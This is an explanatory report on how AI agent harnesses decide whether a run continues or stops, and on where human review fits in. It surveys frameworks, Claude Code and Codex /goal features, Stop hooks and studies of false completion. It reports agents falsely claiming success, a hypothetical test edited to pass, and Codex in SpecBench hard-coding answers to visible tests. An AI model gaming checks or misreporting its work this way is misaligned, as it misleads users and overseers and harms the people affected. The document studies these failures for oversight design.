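# Human review of automated continue-or-stop decisions in AI agent pipelines, and recourse when no person checks them

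## How an agent run proceeds and where a person could review it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools. In each cycle, the model names a tool, such as a command line or a file editor, and a program runs it and returns the result to the model. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of all tool calls on the public API for its Claude models.

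After each pass through the cycle, the continue-or-stop decision determines whether the agent goes on, hands a problem to a person or declares the work finished. A person could make this decision, but in many current tools a model's output settles it, alone or together with a rule that a program computes. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) explains that builders can let a program outside the model control the decision, but then somebody has to write the rule for each task. Many agent frameworks instead let signals from the model influence it. The agent may stop too early and leave a broken result labelled "finished", or keep spending time and money after it has stopped making progress.

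### The login test, turn by turn

Suppose a developer at an online shop has one failing test, in which the shop's program rejects a login with a correct password. The developer opens a coding agent and types "fix the failing login test". The run described below is slightly simplified from one in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

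The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls, applies rules and starts the next turn. The harness adds standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends everything to the model. The model can only produce text, so to run the login test, for example, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness runs the test, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. Each pass through this cycle is called a turn.

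| Turn | Model output | What the harness does | Continue-or-stop decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool call: run the login test | Runs it and returns one failure | Iterate |
| 2 | Tool call: read the login code and the test file | Returns the contents of both files | Iterate |
| 3 | Tool calls: edit the login code, run the test again | Saves the edit, runs the test, returns a pass | Iterate |
| 4 | A short report, with no tool call | Shows the report and ends the run | Complete |

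The test passes in turn 3, and the harness feeds that result back to the model like any other. The run ends one turn later because the model's output contains no tool call. The harness then issues a closing record with the cost of the run and the label "success". In this basic set-up, the label means that the model stopped without an error and without hitting a limit. The harness has not compared the result with what the developer wanted.

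Real runs are often longer than this one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions and found that each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

Vendors define "turn" differently, which matters to anyone who compares their figures or sets a cap on turns. Here, a turn is one pass of the cycle, as in the table. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's reply. By that definition, the login run is a single turn. Anthropic uses the word both ways on different pages.

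### Iterate, escalate or complete

The login run iterates three times and then completes, so it includes two of the three possible continue-or-stop decisions. The third, escalation, would occur if the test needed a test account password that the agent did not have. The model could then produce a question for the developer. By Anthropic's count, missing credentials or access account for 12% of the stops that the model initiates in Claude Code.

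A harness can fail to distinguish a question from a report of success. In Codex, Bolin explains, the closing message often answers the user's request but may also be a follow-up question, and control returns to the user in both cases. A developer at the screen sees the difference at once, but a pipeline that starts the next job whenever a run ends will treat the question as a finished task unless somebody has programmed it to check for questions. Claude Code has a separate tool through which the model can send the user a question, so the harness can recognise an escalation from the tool call. However, under a permission setting that Anthropic offers for agents running with nobody present, the harness refuses calls to this tool. The model can still write in its closing message that it is stuck, but somebody then has to read the message.

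So far the working model has supplied every signal. The developer can also bring in an evaluator, a model that judges whether a stated completion condition holds. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents one version, a command named /goal. The developer writes a condition such as "all tests in test/auth pass". Each time the working model stops, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts:

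- "Not yet met" sends the working model back to work, with the evaluator's reason as guidance.
- "Met" clears the goal, and the harness records it as achieved.
- "Impossible" also clears the goal, but the harness records a failure and the reason for it.

The last verdict is close to an escalation because it records an obstacle for the user, but it includes no request. The evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so in the login run it would judge from the test output in the conversation.

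In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), the user hands over the checking within the run, then inspects the work and writes the next prompt. When the user sets a goal, an evaluator also decides when to stop, but the user still writes the stop condition. This fits a wider division of labour. Anthropic's researchers attributed about 70% of planning decisions, including what counts as done, to people, but only 20% of execution decisions. A model estimated those shares from transcripts, and they exclude non-interactive runs, where people probably make a smaller share of the decisions.

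A programmatic rule is a check that code computes without model judgement. It can use the exit code of the test command, which is zero if every test passed and another number if not. It can also be a cap on turns. A cap of two would have stopped the login run after the model had read the files and before it changed anything. Claude Code can also run a developer's own script each time the model stops, and the script can make the model continue.

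Some programmatic rules act during a run but don't decide whether it stops. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, had the harness run the narrowest relevant test after every edit and return any failure immediately, before the agent could build more edits on a broken one. Such a rule improves the evidence for the next continue-or-stop decision.

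### Why permission is a different decision

In turn 3, the harness may pause and show the developer a prompt to approve or reject the agent's edit to the login code. The decision applies only to that action. If the developer rejects the edit, the harness passes the model a rejection message in place of a tool result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so the refusal alone does not end the run. Even if the developer approves every command, the login may still be broken when the run ends.

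Claude Code has separate switches for decisions about single actions and decisions about whether to continue. Auto mode replaces the prompts for single actions with a classifier, a model that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. The /goal command removes the need for a fresh prompt each time the working model stops. Setting a goal doesn't change the permission settings, so a developer who sets one in manual mode still has to approve the test command, and may spend an afternoon approving commands without ever being asked whether the work should continue. With both switches on, the login run can go from request to report without a person making either kind of decision.

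This configuration is no longer unusual, at least for permissions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions start in auto mode from 14 August 2026 unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user to approve actions. A series of refusals can therefore bring a person back into a run, though only to approve or refuse individual actions, not to decide whether the run should continue.

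### Before a step, during the run, after the result

A person can review an agent run before it starts, while it is under way or after it finishes. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they configured the agent in advance, planned the work with it, monitored it in real time and reviewed what it had produced. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so the interviews show that these practices exist but are weak evidence of how common they are.

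**Before a step**, a person can still prevent all of its effects, and for some actions no later review can make up for missing this one. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) separates code review from action approval for this reason: a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without necessarily leaving a trace in the finished code. But the person sees only the proposal, not its outcome, so the edit in turn 3 may look reasonable and still be the wrong repair. A person who reviews the plan before any step runs can catch a wrong approach with less wasted work, but has even less information to judge it by.

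**During the run**, a person can prevent later steps. Suppose the developer sees after turn 2 that the model is about to change the test so that it expects a rejection, which would make the test pass but leave customers locked out. Pressing the escape key in Claude Code cancels the tool call in progress and makes the agent wait, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If the developer types a correction instead, the current tool calls finish before the model receives it. Neither method undoes earlier turns.

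A person can monitor a run only if its progress is visible. When a developer starts a goal in non-interactive mode with the default text output, nothing appears on the screen until the run ends, and Anthropic warns that a long run can look stuck. In Anthropic's data on interactive sessions, users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted about 5% of the agent's stretches of work, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic interprets the increase as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show how many problems went unnoticed.

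**After the result**, the developer can read the changed lines and reject the repair before it reaches the shop's customers, unless the pipeline has already deployed it. Agents may have reviewed the changes first. A developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* described receiving only changes that agents had already checked for obvious mistakes, failed validations and departures from the specification.

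How much a late reviewer can undo depends on which systems the run changed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can restore the old login code. Anthropic states that these copies do not cover databases, outside services or deployments. If a command in turn 3 had also reset a shared table of customer accounts, the reviewer might not see that in the changed lines, and restoring the files would not bring the accounts back.

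Anthropic found that most unattended stretches in interactive Claude Code sessions are still short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, however, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. By August 2026, the company was describing customers whose agents work overnight and return finished changes for review by morning. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and approval prompts had already become a weak check, since users approved 97% of them. These figures come from a company that sells the longer runs, and the duration figures exclude non-interactive runs, where long unattended stretches would be most likely.

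### The user and the affected person

Every position described so far belongs to the user, the person or firm that starts a run and pays for it. In the login example, the user is the shop, acting through its developer. The shop's customers are affected persons, because the result affects them whether or not they have heard of the tool. A faulty repair may leave them locked out of their accounts, or it may make the program accept any password, which would let strangers in.

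Wang and colleagues ran agents on a public benchmark of customer-service tasks, some of which involved faults on a telephone company's lines. In one run, the task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the measured speed was 27.5. The model marked the task as done, and the harness stopped the run. In a real deployment, the telephone company, as the user, would have a completed run in its records, while the subscriber, as the affected person, would have a slow connection and no way to see the decision that closed the case.

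Some of the actions that are hardest to undo affect people in the subscriber's position. Anthropic's classifier rated only 0.8% of nearly one million sampled tool calls as irreversible, and the company's example is an email to a customer. Retrieving patients' medical records is among the groups of actions with the highest risk scores, and a patient whose record reaches the wrong reader is unlikely to have started the agent. The ratings are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations.

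The user and the affected person have different remedies. The user can write the completion condition, interrupt the run, restore the files and complain to the vendor under whatever contract they have. The affected person can do none of these things and usually has no contract with the vendor, so must go to the firm that used the agent or rely on rights that the law grants without a contract. One person can be both, as when a developer runs an agent on a private project and loses family photographs. In a commercial pipeline they are mostly different people, and the affected person often learns of the decision only when its result arrives.

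## The signals and rules that decide whether a run continues

The run that left the telephone subscriber with a slow line ended because the model called a tool named "done". The harness stops whenever it receives that call, and it did not check whether the line was fast enough. A "completed" label is therefore only as reliable as the signal the harness checks before it stops, which depends in turn on what produced that signal.

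### What the harness reads

Wang and colleagues classify stop decisions by the signal the harness reads. The table below follows their categories and gives one framework for each. A framework is a library of ready-made harness code for building agents.

| What the harness reads | Example | When the run stops | What produces the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text marker | CAMEL | A message contains a fixed "task done" string | The model |
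| The absence of a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK | The model returns text of the expected type and no tool call | The model |
| A dedicated "finished" tool | smolagents, from Hugging Face | The model calls the tool for final answers | The model |
| Typed program state | LlamaIndex Workflows | A step of the program returns a "stop" event | The developer's code |
| A counter | Semantic Kernel, from Microsoft | The number of iterations reaches a maximum, 5 by default | The harness |

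"Typed" state means values whose form the developer has declared in advance, so that code can test them without interpreting a sentence.

A model can signal a stop by writing a text marker or by sending a message without a tool call. If it omits the marker, the run has no normal end. Under the tool-call rule, even a passing remark about progress counts as a stop signal. Wang and colleagues tested both rules on 12 scripted scenarios with eight models. Under the marker rule, 22.7% of runs stopped because the marker was missing. Under the tool-call rule, 45.5% stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted, which handed control to a user who had nothing to add. The task completion rate was still 13 percentage points lower under the marker rule, but that prompt also contained extra reporting instructions, so the stop rule may not account for the whole difference.

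Many harnesses combine signals. The Vercel AI SDK, for example, stops when the model makes no further tool call or, by default, after 20 steps. The step limit guarantees that the run ends, but reaching it is not evidence that the task is complete.

### A survey of 17 frameworks

In an appendix to *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues examined how the loop in each of 17 widely used frameworks decides whether to continue after a turn, and where the signal comes from. They fixed the categories before collecting the answers and required a primary source, a verbatim quotation and an access date for each entry.

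In normal use, 13 of the 17 frameworks relied on a signal that the model generates. LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel and Dify were "runtime-owned", meaning that the framework's own code computes the decision from program state or a counter. The researchers left CrewAI unclassified because its documentation describes a cap on iterations but not how a run ends normally.

Some of the 13 were borderline. LangGraph lets developers write their own conditions for moving between steps, but the researchers classified it by its ready-made agent, which stops when the model makes no tool call. MetaGPT's documentation describes a loop that runs "until the role thinks it is time to stop", without specifying the signal. The count therefore reflects how each framework is usually used, not everything a developer could build with it.

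The survey is good evidence that well-known frameworks routinely let the model decide whether a run continues, but weak evidence of how many deployed pipelines do so. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for agent software in general. They added the last five on 2 September 2026, and all five relied on model signals. Before then, the count was 8 out of 12. The count also gives a framework with a handful of users the same weight as one with millions, and defaults change.

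The researchers also read the source code of five systems that run inside finished products, including the home-automation program Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands. All five check for a tool call rather than a text marker. Home Assistant also caps runs at 10 iterations, and OpenHands caps them at 500. In Pipecat, which developers use to build voice agents, a run can also pause when a tool returns an empty result, because that result triggers no further call to the model.

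OpenHands sets a run's status to FINISHED when the model replies with text and no tool call, even though its code defines FINISHED as having completed the current task. This can mislead anyone who relies on its records. A separate status, STUCK, is for an agent that is in a loop or unable to proceed, but a different part of the program assigns it. If the agent in the login example wrote "I need the password for the test account" and made no tool call, OpenHands would record the run as FINISHED. Wang and colleagues present this as a fact about naming and did not measure how often it happens.

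### Claude Code's /goal, step by step

*Week 20 · May 11–15, 2026* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the Claude Code releases that introduced /goal. While a goal is active, the evaluator reads the conversation each time the working model stops, and only the verdict "not yet met" sends the model back to work. The goal's condition can be up to 4,000 characters long. It also serves as the first instruction, so the harness starts the working model as soon as the developer sets the goal. If a command is still running in the background when the model stops, the harness skips that evaluation and waits for a later stop.

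Anthropic uses "turn" here in its longer sense, meaning everything from when the working model starts until it next stops. The table below uses "stretch" instead, because a turn in this sense can contain dozens of passes through the cycle.

Suppose the developer of the online shop sets the goal "all tests in test/auth pass, or stop after 20 turns", and two of the 12 tests in that folder fail.

| Stretch | What the working model does | What the conversation shows at the stop | Verdict |
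|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests, repairs the login code, runs the tests again | 11 passes and one failure, in the password-reset test | Not yet met: one test still fails |
| 2 | Edits the password-reset code and reports that the tests should now pass | An edit and a claim, but no new test output | Not yet met: no test result since the edit |
| 3 | Runs the tests again | 12 passes | Met |

After the third stretch, the harness clears the goal and writes an "achieved" entry in the transcript. The weak point is the second stretch, where the evaluator could have wrongly accepted the claim. The transcript would then contain the same "achieved" entry for a repair that nobody had tested. The working model could also have run only the password-reset test and reported a pass. The evaluator has no tools, so it can't run the other 11 tests to check. Anthropic advises users to state in the condition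 what would prove the goal is met, such as the test command exiting with code 0, and to add constraints such as "no other test file is modified".

A developer who ends the condition with "or stop after 20 turns" is relying on two models to keep count. Anthropic explains that the working model reports its progress against this clause and that the evaluator judges the clause from the conversation. Claude Code also counts the evaluated turns and shows the number in a status view, but Anthropic doesn't describe that count as enforcing the clause.

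Anthropic also doesn't specify which verdict applies when the 20 turns run out. Read literally, the condition is then met, because it allows either outcome. If the evaluator returns "met" on that basis, the transcript will record an achieved goal while tests are still failing. A developer who uses such a clause should check the last test output as well as the transcript entry.

A goal can also end or pause without a verdict. If the working model answers the evaluator several times in a row without using a tool, the harness prints a warning and returns control to the user, with the goal still set. An error that the user has to fix, such as an exhausted credit balance, clears the goal. After a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, recent versions retry three times in an interactive session and then pause. A pipeline should therefore look for the "achieved" entry rather than assume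 that a goal succeeded because it disappeared.

These details change quickly. The command arrived in version 2.1.139, and the notices about retries and pauses require version 2.1.269 or later.

### A Stop hook that runs a script

A hook is checking code, or a prompt to a model, that the harness runs at a fixed point in a session. A Stop hook runs each time the main agent finishes responding. The /goal command is a Stop hook that uses a model to decide whether the run continues. A developer can instead register a script in a settings file, so that code makes the decision. The script applies to every session the file covers, while a goal applies only to the current session.

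The same repair proceeds differently with a script that runs every test in test/auth. After the first stretch of work, the harness starts the script and gives it session data, including the agent's closing message. The script runs the tests itself, finds one failure, writes an explanation and exits with code 2. The harness then passes the explanation to the working model, which resumes work.

After the second stretch, the script runs the tests again, so the working model's claim that they should pass makes no difference. If the password-reset repair works, the script exits with code 0 and the run ends, one stretch earlier than under /goal. Otherwise, the model receives the actual failure.

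According to Anthropic, exit code 2 blocks the stop and code 0 does not. With any other code, Claude Code by default reports a hook error and lets the run stop, unless the script also prints a valid structured answer. Many test programs exit with code 1 when a test fails, so a developer who registers the bare test command as the hook may find that the run stops despite failing tests, with only an error notice in the transcript. The script has to return code 2 when a test fails.

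Hooks that send the decision to a web service have a similar problem. If the service is down, the harness lets the action go ahead as if the check had passed, unless the developer has set failures to block it.

Stop hooks also run when the agent stops for reasons other than completion. If the agent ends a response by asking for a password, the script finds that the tests still fail and sends the agent back to work without the password. A hook meant to prevent false completion can therefore delay an escalation. After hooks have continued the run eight times in a row, Anthropic's harness overrides the next block and ends the run. The count resets whenever the model calls a tool, so an agent that keeps making useless edits never reaches the cap. The script also receives a field that shows whether a hook has already sent the agent back, which the developer can use to let a second stop through.

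A script can check that 12 tests pass, but not whether a new documentation page explains a feature clearly. For conditions that need this kind of judgment, Claude Code offers two kinds of model-based hook. A prompt hook makes a single call to a model, as /goal does. An agent hook starts a second agent that can read files and search the code, with up to 50 turns of tool use and a default time limit of 60 seconds. An agent hook could have looked for the missing evidence in the second stretch instead of relying on the conversation. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends scripts for production work.

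### Who declares success in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a command with the same name that divides the work differently. Simon Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported its addition to the command-line version on 30 April 2026. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that OpenAI moved it from experimental status to general release on 21 May.

OpenAI uses the name "Codex" for the model and the harness together, which can make it hard to tell which of the two decides. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text both as the starting prompt and as the criterion for deciding whether the task is complete. According to *Follow a goal*, Codex stops when "it's confident it has reached the stopping condition", and users can treat the goal as a background task that they don't need to monitor.

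OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives the clearest answer. The model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear it, or stop it at a budget limit. The working model in Codex declares success by calling a tool, so a goal is an example of the dedicated "finished" signal.

OpenAI requires an audit before that call. When a stretch of work ends, the harness checks that the goal is active and within budget, that no other work is pending and that the user has not typed anything new. It then inserts a prompt that restates the objective and tells the model to compare it with evidence such as changed files, test results or benchmark output. OpenAI says the model should not mark a goal complete merely because it believes the work is probably done.

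This is an instruction to the model, however, and OpenAI describes no second model or program that checks the audit before the harness accepts the result. Willison judged that OpenAI had built the feature mainly from prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn. In the second stretch of the test/auth example, the model that wrote that the tests should pass would also decide whether that statement was good enough. A model that follows the audit prompt would run the tests first, but OpenAI describes nothing that would stop it from skipping that step and marking the goal complete.

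Two unofficial readings of the source code support this account. The GitHub user patleeman (2026), in *Codex /goal Implementation*, found that in the April 2026 code, the model's tool for updating a goal accepted only the value "complete". A Chinese-language analysis, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, found two permitted values, "complete" and "blocked", apparently in a later version. The "blocked" value lets the model record that it can't proceed, which the single-value tool did not allow.

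Codex lets the working model judge success but uses a counter to apply the budget limit. According to patleeman, the harness counts the tokens used (the units of text that a model processes) and changes the goal's status to "budget-limited" when the count reaches the budget. The model cannot set that status. OpenAI also states that reaching the budget is not the same as completing the objective, so a run that exhausts its budget should not appear in the records as a success. Under Claude Code's /goal, a second model judges both success and any turn limit written into the condition.

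Neither company's guide reports how often its command wrongly declares a task complete, so these design differences don't show which one is wrong less often. They do affect where a reviewer would look for errors. In Codex, the reviewer would examine the audit that the working model carried out, and in Claude Code, the evidence that reached the evaluator.

### Why the source of the signal matters more than the rule

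Checks for a text marker, a missing tool call or a status of "complete" are exact, repeatable code. They cannot be more reliable than the signals they test, because the working model writes the marker, leaves out the tool call or chooses the status. If the model is mistaken about the work, the rule will act on that mistake without raising an error.

Stop rules differ in what has to go wrong for the login run to end with a failing test. Under the basic rule, the model only has to write a message without a tool call. In Codex, it has to do a poor audit and then call the tool. Under /goal, a second model, given the conversation, also has to return the wrong verdict.

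Anthropic points out that this second model, a fresh one that did not do the work, decides whether the task is complete. The working model therefore no longer grades itself, but it still chooses which commands to run and so largely determines what the evaluator sees. That evidence also varies in quality, since the conversation may include test output, which the working model did not write, or only that model's closing report on its own work.

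A script that runs the tests at the moment of stopping doesn't need either. It still depends on the test files, which an agent with permission to edit the project can usually change. If the agent changed the login test to expect a rejection, the test would pass. The developer can guard against this by keeping the tests where the agent can't write, or having the script compare the test files with a saved version. Under /goal, the constraint "no other test file is modified" serves the same purpose, but the evaluator again has to judge from the conversation whether it was met.

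Typed program state can also hide a dependence on a model's judgment. In LlamaIndex Workflows, the run stops when a step returns a "stop" event, which is why the survey counts the framework as runtime-owned. But a developer can write that step to return the event when a model judges that the work is finished. The harness would then read typed state, but the model would already have made the decision. To find out whether a model made the decision, a user has to trace the value back to whatever produced it.

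More independent checks take more work, and some tasks have no suitable test. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues recommend that where the state of the task can be read independently, the harness should check the model's report against it and not let the report alone control the run. In the telephone case, the measured and required speeds were both available, and a rule that compared them before accepting the "done" call would have kept the run open.

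## Completion: when a passed check shows that the work is done

Four claims about a finished run are easy to confuse: the agent says the work is done, an evaluator agrees, a test passes, and the user's aim is met. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false. In the login example, the shop's aim is that customers with correct passwords can log in.

| Claim that holds | Next claim, which fails | How this can happen |
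|---|---|---|
| The agent says the work is done | An evaluator agrees | The agent reports a repair but has not run the login test since its last edit, so the evaluator rejects the report |
| An evaluator agrees | A test passes | The conversation shows a pass on the login test, so the evaluator accepts. A run of the whole test folder would fail, because the edit broke password resets |
| A test passes | The user's aim is met | All 12 tests pass, but none uses a password with an accented letter, and customers with such passwords still can't log in |

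A false completion is a run recorded as finished when the task is not done. In every row of the table, the harness would record a false completion if it stopped at the claim in the first column. The opposite error, stopping late, also occurs when an evaluator rejects finished work or an agent reports a finished task as still open.

### How often agents wrongly report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the records the agents were supposed to have changed, using 9,876 runs on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

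Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a message claiming success. These were about 6% of all runs. The 6% figure is closer to what a user needs, because the user sees a success message without knowing whether the run failed. If every successful run also ended with a success message, about 7% of those messages would have been false.

Models varied widely around this average. False claims of success made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

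The share also varied by type of task. It was 45% in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the phone. Advani suggests that this check discouraged false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one set of tasks and 15 false claims.

Advani identified the claims by searching the closing messages for set phrases, and manual checks of 200 messages agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time. A second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids this step because its agents write "success" or "fail" to a database. Among 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success" in 76%. These runs used older models, such as GPT-4o, and came from the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. The figure excludes two other designs, which wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome.

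### Progress reports at different stages of a task

A harness may read a model's report long before the closing message. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether models can report accurately where a task stands at any point. They added one instruction to τ²-bench, requiring every message to the customer to end with one of four tags:

- NEEDS_INFO, while the agent is still gathering information
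- READY, when it is about to act but has changed nothing
- POST_OBS, when it has changed something but the task is unfinished
- COMPLETED, when nothing remains to be done

To find the correct tag, the researchers replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state doesn't show whether the tag should be NEEDS_INFO or READY, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

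Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks, and four of them usually left out the tag. Among the models that reported, accuracy depended heavily on the stage. The table shows the share of correct reports for four OpenAI models in order of release.

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
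| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

The figures for Sol and Astra apply only after the researchers removed the JSON wrapper that these models put around some or all of their replies. With the original parser, Astra scored 0% at every stage. A harness that reads only the bare tag would have found no valid report from Astra, even if the tags were accurate.

Models with low accuracy in the middle of a task mostly placed the work at too early a stage rather than marking it complete. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage before the first action, and only 10–18% were COMPLETED. Astra's errors after completion also placed the work too early, as all of them labeled finished work as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern, with 95% and 74% correct mid-task but only 64% each after completion.

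Astra may have applied a stricter standard for COMPLETED than the benchmark's. It never used the tag at the 18 checkpoints after a handoff to a human agent, or at 42 others where the customer had not yet indicated that the fault was fixed. Waiting for the customer's confirmation would be sensible in a real call centre. But Wang and colleagues detected confirmation with a keyword search, so they could not establish that this was why Astra withheld the tag.

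To control the stage precisely, the researchers also built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios in which each model continued from the same fixed conversations. Across seven models, 0% to 34.5% of reports were correct after the first of two steps, compared with 54.4% to 97.9% once the task was finished. Here most errors were missing reports, or tool calls made when a report was due. Telling the model the true stage did not generally close the gap, so a harness designer can't assume better information about the task will fix the reports.

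In one experiment, researchers withdrew the tool needed for the second of two steps after the first was done, and added a field stating that another system would handle the second step. The task was still unfinished, but the share of responses that reported COMPLETED rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models, with an increase in every model. In a follow-up that tested the two changes separately, each increased false reports of completion.

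A model could reasonably have taken COMPLETED to mean "nothing remains for me to do", and the harness would still close the task even though nobody had carried out the second step. This happens routinely in pipelines that divide work between agents, for example when one agent repairs the login code and another system deploys it. These pipelines need separate signals for "my part is done" and "the task is done", and something other than the first agent has to send the "task is done" signal.

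### What another model can judge from the transcript

An evaluator such as the one behind /goal provides a second opinion on the same conversation. Advani tested five models as judges of this kind, using several prompts, including one that contained the full task specification. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best score was 0.64, and the prompt with the task specification did not exceed it.

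The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success, so they were more suspicious of agents that reported failure than of agents that wrongly reported success. The best judge in the test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger judges may do better.

A much simpler program, trained on the word patterns in labelled runs, had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. Advani compares that 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the two were tested on different sets of runs. Based on the published figures, false successes made up about 7% of the program's set and about 45% of the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have found little more than a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on that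 share. The program also needs retraining for each kind of work, since its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail, or the reverse.

In Advani's customer-service tasks, the transcript usually contained tool results that a careful judge could have used. For some other goals, the transcript contains no decisive evidence. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked an agent to increase sign-ups on a small website. After each change, a program simulated visitors and counted sign-ups, which depended on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear sign-up button. The agent could not access this program, and the researchers tested the barrier before every run.

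The experiment compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. Each was tested in three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total, and every run started at about 33 sign-ups. The agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, but the measured number of sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them.

| What decided whether to keep a change | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes with no measured gain | Average sign-ups, best and final |
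|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 6.0 of 6 | 56% | 95.0, then 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files and changes | 3.0 of 6 | 44% | 100.0, then 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 2.7 of 6 | 0%, by definition | 113.0, then 113.0 |

In one run that relied on the agent's report, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer testimonials and other plausible features, each of which slightly reduced sign-ups. The run ended at 91 sign-ups, with six changes recorded as improvements.

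The stronger model, which had instructions to reject changes by default, accepted a redesigned page header that reduced sign-ups by 23 and rejected 37.5% of the changes that helped. It could read everything on the page, but the page contained no information about how the simulated visitors would respond.

The researchers also gave the same judge a task whose requirements it could check in the files, such as an email field, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge accepted no unproductive changes, but half of the changes accepted on the basis of the agent's own report still achieved nothing. A competent evaluator can therefore be enough when the files contain the evidence. Anthropic assumes this when it advises writing conditions around test output.

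This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model, one judge and simulated visitors. The 44% is four of nine accepted changes. During the study, Park and Choi widened their definition of the error to include changes that made things worse. The original definition counted only changes with an effect of exactly zero, and under it all three methods would have scored 0%. They disclose this, and the wider definition is more sensible, since accepting a harmful change is worse than accepting a useless one.

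A more basic objection is that the researchers chose how the visitors respond, so they could have built in the judge's failure. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly. They cite reports from large online experiments that around two-thirds of ideas experts find plausible don't improve the target measure. These reports support the direction of the result but not the 44% figure.

The measured number could also improve without serving the user's aim. In one cycle the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, and sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would inflate the count with unverified accounts. Park and Choi had to record this as an error by the judge, although many website owners would have agreed with the rejection.

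### Visible tests and held-out tests

Software tests share this weakness, because an agent can pass the tests it sees without building what the user asked for. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent received a written specification and visible tests that each covered one feature. The researchers held back a second set of tests that combined the same features. For a database program, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test requires both in one query.

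The gap is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the outer program chose which version to develop further.

In the most extreme case, Codex was meant to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the answers in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked them up. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The outer program selected versions by their visible score, so it discarded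 the real compiler in favour of the table.

Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature as a separate piece of code and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, so the visible result overstated how much of the program worked. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out results "reward hacking", which usually means exploiting a measure without achieving its purpose. Part of the gap, though, probably arises because combining features is harder than building them one at a time.

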